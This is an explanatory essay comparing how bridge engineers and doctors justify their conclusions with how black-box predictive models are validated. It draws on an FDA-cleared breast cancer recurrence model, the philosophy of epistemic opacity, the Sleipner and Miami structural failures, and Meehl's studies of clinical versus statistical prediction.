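# Whether the standards of justification used for engineering designs and clinical judgements can be applied to black-box predictive models

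## What it means to justify a prediction

To justify a prediction is to give good grounds for believing it and, if someone means to act on it, for acting on it. Engineers and doctors have long had ways of doing this. An engineer who designs a bridge leaves calculations that another engineer can check, and a doctor who makes a diagnosis can name the findings behind it. Machine-learning models, which a computer produces by fitting a formula to many past examples, usually come with nothing comparable. Their makers instead report how often the model's predictions were right in past cases. Philosophers, statisticians, doctors and regulators disagree about whether such a record can take the place of reasons.

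A driver about to cross a new bridge might ask why she should believe it will hold. The engineers could show her the loads they assumed, the strength of the steel and the calculations that connect the two. If she couldn't follow them, she could hire someone to check each line for mistakes. A patient told he has pneumonia can ask his doctor for the same kind of justification. The doctor can point to his fever, the sounds in his chest and a shadow on the X-ray, and can name the other illnesses she considered. She may find it hard to explain how she weighed one finding against another, but the reasons she gives are specific to him.

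A woman who has had surgery for early breast cancer may want to know how likely the disease is to appear elsewhere in her body. On 4 May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a program for this purpose called ArteraAI Breast (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a laboratory uploads scanned slides of the tumour, along with the patient's age, the tumour's size and whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes. A deep-learning system, which is a many-layered network of simple arithmetic units whose settings were tuned automatically on past cases, turns these into a score. The patient's report contains the score, a label of Low or High, and rates of distant spread among the patients in the validation study.

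If a patient asks why her label is High, her doctor can tell her that her score fell above a cut-off. The doctor can add that in the validation study, patients above the cut-off had an estimated five-year risk of distant spread of 8.7%, compared with 0.9% for those below it. These figures are useful, but they describe other people, and nobody can show her the steps that led from her tissue to her score.

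### Reasons and records

The woman's program is a **black-box model**, a predictive system whose outputs people can observe but whose route from input to output they cannot follow in useful terms. The developers could presumably print out every number in the network, but this would not make the route understandable. The bridge engineers have **inspectable reasoning**, which means a competent outsider can check each step from premises to conclusion. **Case-level justification** means grounds for believing that a particular output is right, beyond the system's general record. **Aggregate validation** means measuring how often a system is right over a set of cases with known answers.

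Inspectable reasoning and case-level justification often go together, but either can exist without the other. A biopsy that confirms a model's prediction gives case-level justification for that patient, even if nobody has looked inside the model. An engineer's calculation may be open to inspection at every line but lack case-level justification because it uses a wrong figure for the soil.

An example in the FDA summary shows how a good overall record can leave one case in doubt. Three laboratories each scanned the same 50 tissue samples on five different days. On one make of scanner, 47 of the samples got the same label all fifteen times. One borderline sample came out Low on every scan at the second laboratory and High on every scan at the third. The patient it came from would want to know this. She could not learn it from the overall agreement figure, but she could learn it, at least roughly,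 from how close her score lies to the cut-off. That is evidence about her own case, and it can be obtained without looking inside the network.

### Explaining, believing, acting

A person who asks "why?" about a model's output may want to know how it arose, or may want grounds for believing it or acting in response to it. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) describes a bank's computer that rejects a credit card application. He observes that an applicant who asks why wants reasons that would justify the refusal, not just a causal explanation.

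Knowing how an output arose seems neither necessary nor sufficient to justify believing it. Most people trust a digital thermometer without knowing how it works, and Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, notes that philosophers of science have long argued over whether an instrument's user needs to know this. Sometimes learning how an output arose destroys belief in it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background.

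*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a correct prediction can rest on bad grounds, and that an outcome can occur even though a well-founded forecast gave it a low probability. The paper's main example is an employer whose model accurately predicts how long employees stay. He takes a forecast of a short stay as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and he rejects her. But people also leave jobs because of working conditions or better offers, so the model's accuracy does not by itself justify his judgement of her character, let alone the rejection.

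Acting on a prediction needs its own justification, because the decision depends on what the action would bring about. Mamounas, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Multimodal–Multitask Deep Learning Approach*, built another opaque model of breast cancer recurrence and applied it to patients from a trial of five extra years of letrozole, a hormone drug, against placebo. The drug cut the ten-year risk of distant recurrence by 4.09 percentage points in patients whom the model put at high risk, against 0.49 in the low-risk group. But the proportional reduction in the rate of recurrence was similar in the two groups, roughly 39% and 34%, and a statistical test found no clear difference. The model therefore identified patients at higher risk but, on this evidence, not patients who respond better to letrozole. Nor can an accuracy figure settle whether a four-point reduction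 in risk is worth five more years of the drug.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers discussed opacity in computer simulations before deep learning became common. Humphreys defined it relative to a person and a time. A process is *epistemically opaque* to X at time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. The same program may therefore be opaque to its user but not to its author.

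Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reworked the definition of opacity. They took the process to be a justification, with premises, steps and a conclusion, so that the "relevant elements" became its steps. They then divided knowing the steps into having access to them and being able to survey them, which means checking the justification in a finite time. A computer may discard its steps faster than anyone can read them, or it may keep them all but produce too many for anyone to check. In their final wording, a process is opaque to X at t if and only if X lacks access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of the justification. Read strictly, the "and" means that a process is not opaque to someone with a full printout of the steps, even if the printout is too long to check. Their discussion treats either failure as enough for opacity, which seems the better reading.

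What counts as a step depends on what X already knows. An engineer who understands an adding circuit may treat an addition as a single step. Durán and Formanek argue that a short machine-code program that displays "hello world" is not opaque at all to someone who knows the hardware that well.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds both definitions too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still fail to grasp how the steps relate to one another, or how the result would have differed if one of them had gone differently. In that case, she does not understand why the result arose. He proposes calling a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

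Susan's predicament is worse with a machine-learning model than with the simulations Beisbart had in mind. A climate simulation works out the consequences of equations that physicists have reasons to accept, so checking its steps supports the result if the equations are right. If Susan checks every multiplication inside a recurrence model, she establishes only that this network produces this score for this slide. The arithmetic gives her no reason to think that the cancer will return, because the numbers in the network came from fitting past cases and not from any premise about tumours. This is a bigger problem than the length of the computation. Unless somebody can translate the computation into claims about tumours, as explanation methods attempt to do, it is not an argument for the claim about the patient.

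### Secrecy, complexity and unknown causes

People also use "black box" for situations that need quite different remedies. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when, for example, a bank could find out why its system refused a customer but does not tell her, "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when experts could not remove it even with their best efforts. A disclosure rule can fix shallow opacity, but it would give the cancer patient only a file of numbers that does not explain the prediction.

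Complex calculations can still be transparent. The calculations for a large bridge may be far too long for one person to check, but engineers can divide them among several checkers because each part makes sense by itself. Simple rules, meanwhile, do not guarantee transparency. Beisbart mentions Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few easy rules, whose outcomes people find very hard to understand.

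People can also be ignorant of the causes of the thing predicted, even when everybody can follow the computation. Mukundan and colleagues use the example of disease counts. Suppose a health office has recorded about 100 cases a week for months and forecasts about 100 for next week. The calculation is easy to check, and the forecast may be sound. But 100 cases could mean 200 infections of which doctors detect half, or 1,000 of which they detect a tenth. More counts of the same kind can't show which is true. The climate simulation is the opposite case, because scientists know a good deal about the causes but nobody can follow the whole computation.

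### How a model's record comes about

A developer starts with past cases whose outcomes are known, such as slides from patients whom doctors then followed for years. The training procedure repeatedly compares the network's outputs with those outcomes and adjusts the settings to reduce the error, until the network fits the training cases well. This fit is little evidence that the network will predict new cases well. Grote and colleagues remark that a deep network will closely fit even pure noise and then fail on new cases, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

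Developers train a model on one set of cases and measure its success on another, the **held-out test** set. The test cases must play no part in choosing the model. If a developer tries twenty models on them and keeps the best, that model's score will overstate how well it predicts new cases, so strictly speaking a test set should be used only once.

If the developer keeps to this, and if the test cases are a random sample from the population on which people will use the model, the test comes with a guarantee. Write *a* for the model's true accuracy on that population, *s* for its success rate on *N* test cases, and δ for the size of error that would matter. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard results behind such guarantees, states that

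P(|*s* − *a*| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2*N*δ²).

The ArteraAI validation study had 1,271 cases. For that sample size and an error of five percentage points, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.0035, so there is less than a 0.4% chance that the test misjudges the accuracy by that much. This probability applies before the sample is drawn, and an unlucky sample will still mislead. The inequality no longer applies once the model is used on cases that differ from those in the test (distribution shift).

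Validation studies seldom test a model on a random sample of future patients. The ArteraAI developers used 11,935 patients from six earlier studies to build the program and set its cut-off, then tested it on patients from three US sites. Mamounas and colleagues trained their model on 2,271 patients from one trial and tested it on 4,300 from another. Testing on patients from new institutions is more demanding than randomly splitting one dataset, because a random split can leave the same artefact in both halves, as Mukundan and colleagues warn.

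Accuracy alone is a poor summary when the outcome is rare. In the ArteraAI study, 45 of the 1,271 patients had a recorded distant spread within five years, so a rule that labelled everyone Low would have been right about 96% of the time and useless. The counts in the FDA summary give a better picture:

| Label | Distant spread within five years | No recorded spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 406 | 444 |
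| Low | 7 | 820 | 827 |
| Total | 45 | 1,226 | 1,271 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 38 of 45, or 84%. **Specificity** is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag, here 820 of 1,226, or 67%. Both figures are rough because they count everyone without a recorded spread as free of it for five years, though follow-up evidently ended sooner for some. The sensitivity is also based on only 45 people, so a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 71% to 92%. Over nine in ten patients with the High label had no recorded spread in the five years, which is closer to what the woman with that label was asking about than either figure.

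Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off. Lowering it flags more people, which can raise sensitivity but risks more false alarms. ArteraAI's developers chose theirs partly to keep enough patients in each group for later statistical analysis, so "High" does not mark a natural boundary in the disease.

The **AUC**, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a model's performance over all possible cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity), and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Prediction of OncotypeDX recurrence score using hematoxylin and eosin-stained whole slide images*, a model that estimates the result of a 21-gene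 test from slides alone reached AUCs of 0.836 and 0.817 on two outside groups of patients. At a sensitivity of 97%, it could classify only 22% and 16.3% of those patients as low-risk. The model was evaluated against the gene test's score, which is itself a prediction. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every risk a model predicts would not change its AUC.

### The question

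Suppose that a black-box model has passed a properly conducted held-out test on a great many patients like the woman with breast cancer, and that this record is the only justification anyone can give her for its prediction. Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Others would want reasons specific to her case. Whether a good enough record can make such reasons unnecessary may also depend on whether the prediction only prompts another scan or decides whether she has chemotherapy, and on how good the alternatives are. Whether the record is good enough depends on how often the model is right, how many cases show it, and how closely those cases resemble hers.

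## How engineers justify a bridge design

Engineers justify a bridge design by showing that every part can carry more load than it will have to, and by having someone else check the calculations.

### From loads to an independent check

Suppose an engineer is designing a concrete beam for a small footbridge, ten metres long and supported at each end. She starts with the loads. The beam and its share of the deck weigh 10 kilonewtons (kN) per metre, roughly a tonne, and a dense crowd adds 8 kN per metre. A reviewer can work out the weight from the drawings and the density of concrete, and look up the crowd load in the design code, the set of rules that engineers in her country follow.

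She then increases both loads to allow for uncertainty. American bridge engineers multiply the weight of the structure by 1.25 and the weight of pedestrians, which is harder to predict, by 1.75, according to *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a footbridge that fell in Miami. With these load factors, her beam must carry 1.25 × 10 + 1.75 × 8 = 26.5 kN per metre. The reviewer can see which factor she applied to each load.

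Structural analysis calculates the forces inside the beam from the loads. If a load *w* per metre is spread evenly over a length *L*, the bending moment (the turning effect that makes the beam sag) is greatest in the middle, where it equals *wL*²/8, or 331 kN·m here. The shear force, which tends to slide one slice of the beam past the next, is greatest at the ends, where it equals *wL*/2, or 132.5 kN. Both formulas follow from the balance of forces, so the reviewer can derive them. He should also check whether the supports leave the ends free to turn, because the bending formula assumes that they do.

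The engineer then works out the beam's resistance. Concrete cracks easily when stretched, so steel bars near the bottom of the beam take the tension. Suppose the bars have a total area of 2,000 mm², yield at 500 N/mm² and lie 450 mm below the centre of the compressed concrete. The beam can then resist a moment of 2,000 × 500 × 450 N·mm, or 450 kN·m. She multiplies this by a resistance factor, say 0.9, in case the steel is weaker than expected or slightly out of place, which leaves 405 kN·m. Demand divided by capacity is 331/405, or 0.82, so the beam passes because the limit is 1. The reviewer can count the bars on the drawings, and an inspector can later count them on site.

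The engineer has to repeat the comparison for shear, for every joint and for every stage of construction, since a half-built bridge may carry its weight differently from a finished one. For all but the simplest bridges, a computer does most of these calculations. Finite element programs divide the structure into many small pieces and solve the equations of equilibrium for all the pieces together. Nobody reads every line of such a computation, so it is opaque in Humphreys's sense. But the equations come from mechanics, and the results have to agree with simpler calculations. A reviewer can check that the forces at the supports add up to the weight of the bridge, or model the whole bridge again. The NTSB notes that Florida's transport department requires outside reviewers to use different programs and processes from the designer's.

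### The reliability index

The safety factors look arbitrary, but engineers can relate them to a probability of failure. Let *R* be the beam's resistance and *S* the effect of the load on it, in the same units. The beam fails if the margin *R* − *S* is zero or less. Suppose that *R* and *S* are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The margin is then normal too. Its mean is the difference between the two means. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, because uncertainty about the load and uncertainty about the strength both widen its spread. The **reliability index**, β, is the number of standard deviations by which the mean margin exceeds zero:

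β = (mean of *R* − mean of *S*) / √(variance of *R* + variance of *S*)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*.

If the resistance has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the load effect has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.15, then

β = (2.0 − 1.0) / √(0.0400 + 0.0225) = 1.0 / 0.25 = 4.

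Φ(−4) is about 0.00003, so the calculated probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000.

European engineers work to a family of standards called the Eurocodes. BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the British edition of the standard that underlies the others, recommends minimum values of β. Both these values and the recommended independence of the checker increase with the harm a failure would do. The probabilities below are calculated from β using the formula above.

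| Consequences of failure | Examples | Minimum β over 50 years | Implied probability of failure | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Farm buildings, greenhouses | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 | The designer |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | Other people, under the firm's own procedure |
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 9 in 1,000,000 | A different organisation |

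Engineers can turn a target β into a design rule by choosing a pessimistic strength and a pessimistic load and requiring the strength to be at least as large as the load. The Eurocode normally places the strength 0.8β standard deviations below its mean and the load 0.7β standard deviations above its mean, where β is the target. For the example beam and a target of 3.8, the strength is 2.0 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.20 = 1.39 and the load is 1.0 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.15 = 1.40. The beam narrowly fails this check, even though its own β of 4 exceeds the target, because the fixed multipliers are slightly conservative in this case.

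These probabilities depend on the far tails of the distributions, where engineers have the least data, so they are not forecasts of how many bridges will fall. If the standard deviation of the beam's strength were 0.25 instead of 0.20, β would drop to 3.4 and the probability of failure would rise almost tenfold, to 3 in 10,000. The probability also depends on the shape of the distributions. The committee behind the Eurocode targets used normal distributions for variable loads for simplicity, but acknowledged that extreme-value distributions would be more appropriate. A rate of 3 in 100,000 would also be hard to check by observation, because engineers would have to follow an enormous number of similar bridges.

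The calculation also leaves out human error, which BSI's text warns has a significant effect on how often structures fail. The text calls the probabilities "only notional values". *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), likewise applies to structures as designed, not as built. It puts main bridges in the high-consequence class and, at normal safety costs, suggests a β of 4.4 for a single year, or about five failures in a million. The Eurocode has 5.2, or about one in ten million. This fiftyfold gap is less alarming than a gap between measured failure rates would be if, as *Reliability Requirements* puts it, calculated risk is a comparative measure that belongs to the analysis and not to the physical structure.

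Most of the Eurocode's safety factors did not come from such calculations. According to BSI, they were calibrated mainly to long experience of building, and code-writers seldom use fully probabilistic methods because they often lack the data. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* later estimated the reliability that the rules imply. It was above the target on average but varied widely, and a non-negligible share of design situations fell short. The targets for the next generation of Eurocodes were still under discussion when Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) proposed a way to recalibrate the factors in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*. So a bridge's justification also rests partly on a record. An engineer can show why her beam meets the code, but part of the reason the load factor is 1.25 is that structures built with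 about that much margin have mostly stood.

### Formulas fitted to tests

Some of the formulas in engineering calculations also come from fitting curves to data. Naser (2025), in *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models*, gives the example of Abrams's law, which predicts the compressive strength of concrete from the ratio of water to cement by weight:

strength = *A* / *B*^(water/cement)

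For concrete 28 days old, *A* is 96.55 and *B* is 8.2. A mix with half as much water as cement should reach a strength of 96.55 / 8.2^0.5, or 33.7 megapascals (MPa). At a ratio of 0.6, the prediction falls to 27.3 MPa. Engineers know roughly why extra water weakens concrete. It evaporates and leaves pores. But no theory of pores gives the number 96.55, which came from tests, and engineers have to find new constants for different materials. The law also fails for very dry mixes, where the cement has too little water to react fully.

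The formula for shear in concrete beams is more worrying, because engineers relied on it for decades before they corrected it. Steel loops called stirrups can carry much of the shear, but many slabs and some beams have none and depend on the concrete. In *Shear and Diagonal Tension*, ACI-ASCE Committee 326 (1962), a joint body of American concrete and civil engineers, fitted a formula to the loads at which other researchers' test beams had cracked. The committee also offered a simpler version, in which the concrete can carry a shear stress of 2√*f*, where *f* is its compressive strength and both are in pounds per square inch (psi). For 4,000 psi concrete this is 126 psi. This version does not include the beam's depth, so it allows the same stress in a very thick slab as in a shallow beam.

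Deep beams without stirrups are weaker for their size. Zdeněk Bažant, an engineer at Northwestern University, published a theoretical correction in 1984 and proposed it for the American building code the same year. Northwestern Engineering's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant's Size Effect Law Adopted* describes the long delay that followed, during which researchers ran computer models and gathered test results from around the world. Some engineers wanted to fit a regression line to those results, which would have made strength fall with the cube root of depth. In Bažant's theory, strength falls with the square root of depth in very deep beams, so the two formulas differ most for beams that laboratories rarely test.

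Kuchma, Wei and colleagues (2019) set out the revised rule in *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete*. For an ordinary concrete beam with no force along its length, the allowable stress is now

8 × λ × ρ^(1/3) × √*f*, with λ = √(2 / (1 + *d*/10)) and never more than 1,

where ρ is the proportion of lengthwise steel and *d* is the depth in inches. With 1% steel, a beam 10 inches deep gets 1.72√*f* and a beam 40 inches deep gets 1.09√*f*, little more than half of what the old formula allowed. Engineers may still use the old formula in beams with at least a minimum of stirrups.

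Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*, loaded a strip representing part of a slab four metres thick and concluded that the earlier provisions, which ignored depth, "are unsafe". They also found that a minimum amount of stirrups suppresses the effect of depth, which supports the exception. Precast concrete manufacturers were less pleased with the change. Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update* reports that the change lowers the calculated shear capacity by about 30 to 40%, especially in sections with little steel.

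### Naser's charge of inconsistency

Naser thinks engineers are inconsistent when they accept formulas like these but distrust machine learning, since both come from fitting data. To support this, he applied symbolic regression, a machine-learning method that searches for a formula, to published strength measurements of normal-strength concrete mixes. Given only the water–cement ratio, it returned a formula of the same form as Abrams's law. He reports an R² (the share of the variation in strength that a formula accounts for) of 0.926 for the new formula, compared with 0.724 for Abrams's law.

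The size of that gap is doubtful. When Naser gave twelve standard algorithms the water–cement ratio alone, the best reached only 0.66. His stronger evidence for machine learning is a trial that used all the ingredients and the age of the concrete, in which gradient boosting, a black-box method, reached 0.948. He also describes a machine-made formula for the strength of concrete-filled steel columns as more accurate than the formulas in three building codes, but by his own figures its average error was 232, higher than the Eurocode formula's 194.

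Naser also suggests that engineers might treat the older formulas differently because they have vetted them for decades, know their limits, and can trace how each variable affects the answer. He suspects that people trust the formulas partly because they have used them for so long, which he calls "empirical inertia".

His charge succeeds against the view that engineers use only what they can derive from physics, but it is weaker against the claim that they use only what they can examine. Abrams's law has one variable, so an engineer can plot the whole law, mark where the test results lie and see that it never predicts more strength from more water. She can vary one input of a gradient-boosting model at a time, but with eight inputs she cannot check every combination, and the model may behave oddly in one nobody tried. Reading a formula can also expose faults. The machine-made column formula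 adds a term in cubic millimetres to terms in units of force, which makes no physical sense unless its constants carry hidden units. The code's √*f* has a similar flaw, since the square root of a pressure is not a pressure, and engineers have to change the constant when they switch to metric units.

Long use is limited evidence that a design formula is correct. Most beams never carry anything near their design load, so safety factors can hide a one-third overestimate of strength for years. The shear formula remained in use for over half a century in this way. But anyone who read it could see that it omitted depth, and could build a deep beam to test whether that mattered. A black-box model with depth as an input might have learned the effect, or it might have learned nothing reliable about beams deeper than those in its data, and its users would have had more trouble telling which.

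### Two failures that checking missed

On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a Norwegian fjord to test it when they heard a loud bang. The structure sank within 18 minutes. *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports the findings of an inquiry led by the operator, Statoil. The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements, and where the wall failed, the computed shear forces were 53% of the correct values. They had also detailed the steel badly and had not designed the joint separately from the walls. The investigators concluded that even the right forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own analysis.

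*The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Industriminne Draugen, 2018) reports that the builder's own investigation reached the same main conclusion. A more careful finite element analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres. It had failed at about 65, so the method was capable of predicting the accident. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* adds that steel bars half a metre longer would have let the joint withstand about 20 metres more water. Statoil's investigators said that the companies' internal controls should have caught the errors, but that the designers had relied on the computer's results with few independent evaluations.

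The Miami bridge that the NTSB investigated was being built for Florida International University when its 174-foot main span fell onto a road open to traffic on 15 March 2018, killing a bridge worker and five people in vehicles. A joint between a sloping concrete member and the deck had given way. The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had allowed for a force of just under 1,000 kips there (a kip is a thousand pounds of force). After the collapse, four government engineers each modelled the bridge with different software and calculated a force of between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. One of FIGG's own models, of the completed bridge, had given about 2,000 kips, but the firm did not use that result for the joint, and the investigators could not determine why.

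FIGG also overestimated what the joint could resist. The bridge's weight pushed the sloping member along the deck but also pressed it down, which helped the joint to grip. A cautious engineer assumes a low weight when weight helps, and the code provides a factor of 0.90 for this. FIGG used 1.25, the factor for weight that does harm. A reviewer can find this kind of mistake by reading the calculation, and an outside firm, Louis Berger, was supposed to review it. Louis Berger first bid $110,000 for work that included the joints, then agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks instead of ten. It certified the design without analysing the joints or the stages of construction, and later told investigators that the budget and the time had not allowed it to do so.

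Both structures failed because of gross errors, which the reliability index leaves out and independent checking is meant to catch. A β of 4 or 5 would not have shown that the Miami bridge was safe, because it would have been calculated from the wrong forces. Cracks appeared at the joint about three weeks before the collapse and grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers often accept. By then, the state of the concrete was better evidence of the bridge's safety than the calculations were. According to the NTSB, one contributing cause of the collapse was that FIGG's engineer failed to recognise what the cracks meant.

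Inspection let investigators identify both errors afterwards and say what to change, although its failure to catch them beforehand gives some reason to doubt that it adds much to a good record. Designers could analyse such joints separately, and reviewers in Florida could check the force at every one, as NTSB recommended. But an investigator knows where the structure broke, while a reviewer has to search all of it, so errors are harder to catch beforehand than they seem in hindsight. Inspection also depends on how much of their reasoning engineers write down. FIGG's calculations for the stage at which the bridge fell were so sparse that the government's engineers could not identify the source of the error in the forces.

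These inquiries can't show how often checking works, because an error that a reviewer catches never leads to a collapse. If a black-box model had chosen the amount of steel in the Miami bridge's joint, an engineer could still have calculated the forces from mechanics and seen that the steel was insufficient. But she could not have found the mistaken step in the model's reasoning, so she would have had less idea which of its other designs to worry about. Her check would also have depended on a theory of how bridges stand up, and nobody has a theory that good for many of the things people want to predict, including whether a cancer will return.

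## How doctors justify a diagnosis, and the charge of a double standard

Doctors can calculate much less from biology than engineers can from mechanics, so they justify their conclusions largely by giving reasons that other doctors can question. A physician who consults a specialist might ask whether the specialist took the patient's kidneys into account, or how much one blood result affected the advice. Swartout (1983) argued in *XPLAIN* that a program that gives medical advice should be able to answer such questions too. He thought most physicians would reject a program that only collected data and returned an answer.

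Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which MIT researchers had built to recommend doses of the heart drug digitalis. The toxic dose is not far above the useful one, and patients vary in how sensitive they are. In 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

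The program could not have given that answer. It could print its steps in English because they were in its code, but the code did not include the medical reasons for them, which only its designers knew. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Justifying the program's steps to a doctor requires explaining why they were reasonable, as well as describing them.

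Swartout's own system, XPLAIN, wrote large parts of the advisor from two stores of knowledge. One contained facts about the heart. For example, low potassium and digitalis both make parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to set the beat, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The other contained general methods, such as checking for anything that might make a patient unusually sensitive to a drug. XPLAIN recorded how it combined the two and used this record to justify the advisor's recommendations. Nobody can justify in this way the advice of a network fitted to past cases, because no one went through the medical reasoning to build it.

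### What a stated diagnosis contains

The doctor who told the patient he has pneumonia found a fever of 39°C, a crackling sound at the base of his right lung and a white patch in the same place on the X-ray. She considered heart failure, which also causes crackles, but it usually affects both lungs and does not cause a fever. She can also explain how an infection produces the crackles and the white patch. The air sacs fill with fluid, which crackles as air moves through it and blocks some of the X-rays.

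A colleague can check all of this. He can listen to the chest and look at the X-ray, and he might object that she has not ruled out a blood clot in the lung, which can also cause a patch and a fever. If he is right, she knows which test to order next.

Many accepted diagnoses come with less justification. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) compares the output of a black-box model with a diagnosis of exclusion, which a doctor reaches by ruling out everything else, and with an "idiopathic" disease, whose cause nobody knows. It also quotes the view that opaque decisions without a theory behind them are common in medicine, where doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work.

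Even a full rationale doesn't explain how the doctor recognised what she saw. To an experienced doctor, the patch on the X-ray may simply look like pneumonia. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) observe in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that an expert who recognises a lesion at a glance cannot state her grounds for doing so, and that a colleague who accepts the report relies on a process he cannot reconstruct. A doctor's rationale also seldom includes numbers, and she probably could not say how many patients with the same findings turn out to have something else.

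### Clinical against statistical prediction

If reasoning about the individual makes doctors more accurate, they should do better than a formula that uses only a few facts about each person. Researchers have been testing this since the 1920s. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each man were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting which men would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

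In a 1941 study, the psychologist Wittman used a 30-item scale, with weights she set by judgement, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists were right for about 45%. The psychiatrists may have had an unfair advantage, because the hospital's own staff judged the outcomes. But the scale still depended on clinical skill, because its items came from social histories and psychiatric examinations, and some required considerable interpretation.

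In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical methods did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one, and that one was later corrected to a tie. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported much the same result from nearly 100 studies.

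Grove and Meehl then summarised a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, covering 136 studies and 617 separate comparisons. The pooled studies used different measures of accuracy, so the researchers had to put them on a common scale. They converted each hit rate *p* to arcsin √*p* and treated differences of less than 0.1 as ties. A clinician who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time differ by

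arcsin √0.6 − arcsin √0.5 = 0.886 − 0.785 = 0.101,

which just counts as a win for the formula. On this scale, the formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the remaining 64 were ties. The full report, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, came out in 2000. It put the average advantage of the mechanical methods at about 10%, and found a substantial advantage in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

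In most of these studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more information than the clinicians. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference. The eight studies in which clinicians outperformed the formula had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

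Ties made up nearly half of the results, and how to treat them depends on what else people want. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in favour of the formula because formulas usually cost less. A patient who wants to discuss the reasons for a prediction might prefer the doctor. But most of the formulas were easier to inspect than the clinicians were. Anyone can read Burgess's list of 21 facts and redo the count, but nobody can check a psychiatrist's impression of a prisoner that way. The research gives good grounds for doubting that expert judgement adds accuracy, but little evidence about whether anything is lost when the formula is unreadable.

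### The broken leg

Meehl gave a famous example of when someone should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. It would be sensible to disregard the equation, because broken legs are too rare for it to include, but they are easy to identify, and a man in a plaster cast is very unlikely to go out.

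Clinicians often believe they have found an exception to a formula when they haven't. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80 patients out of 100, and a doctor overrules it for ten of them. Each time, she either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. If she chose the ten at random, she would on average correct two and spoil eight, leaving 74 right answers. To improve on the formula, she has to choose patients for whom it is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong for only a fifth of patients overall.

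Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians tried to identify progressive brain dysfunction from test results. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% by themselves and in 75% when they could see the rule's answer, so they would have done better by always following it. Dawes and colleagues conclude that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions to statistical rules.

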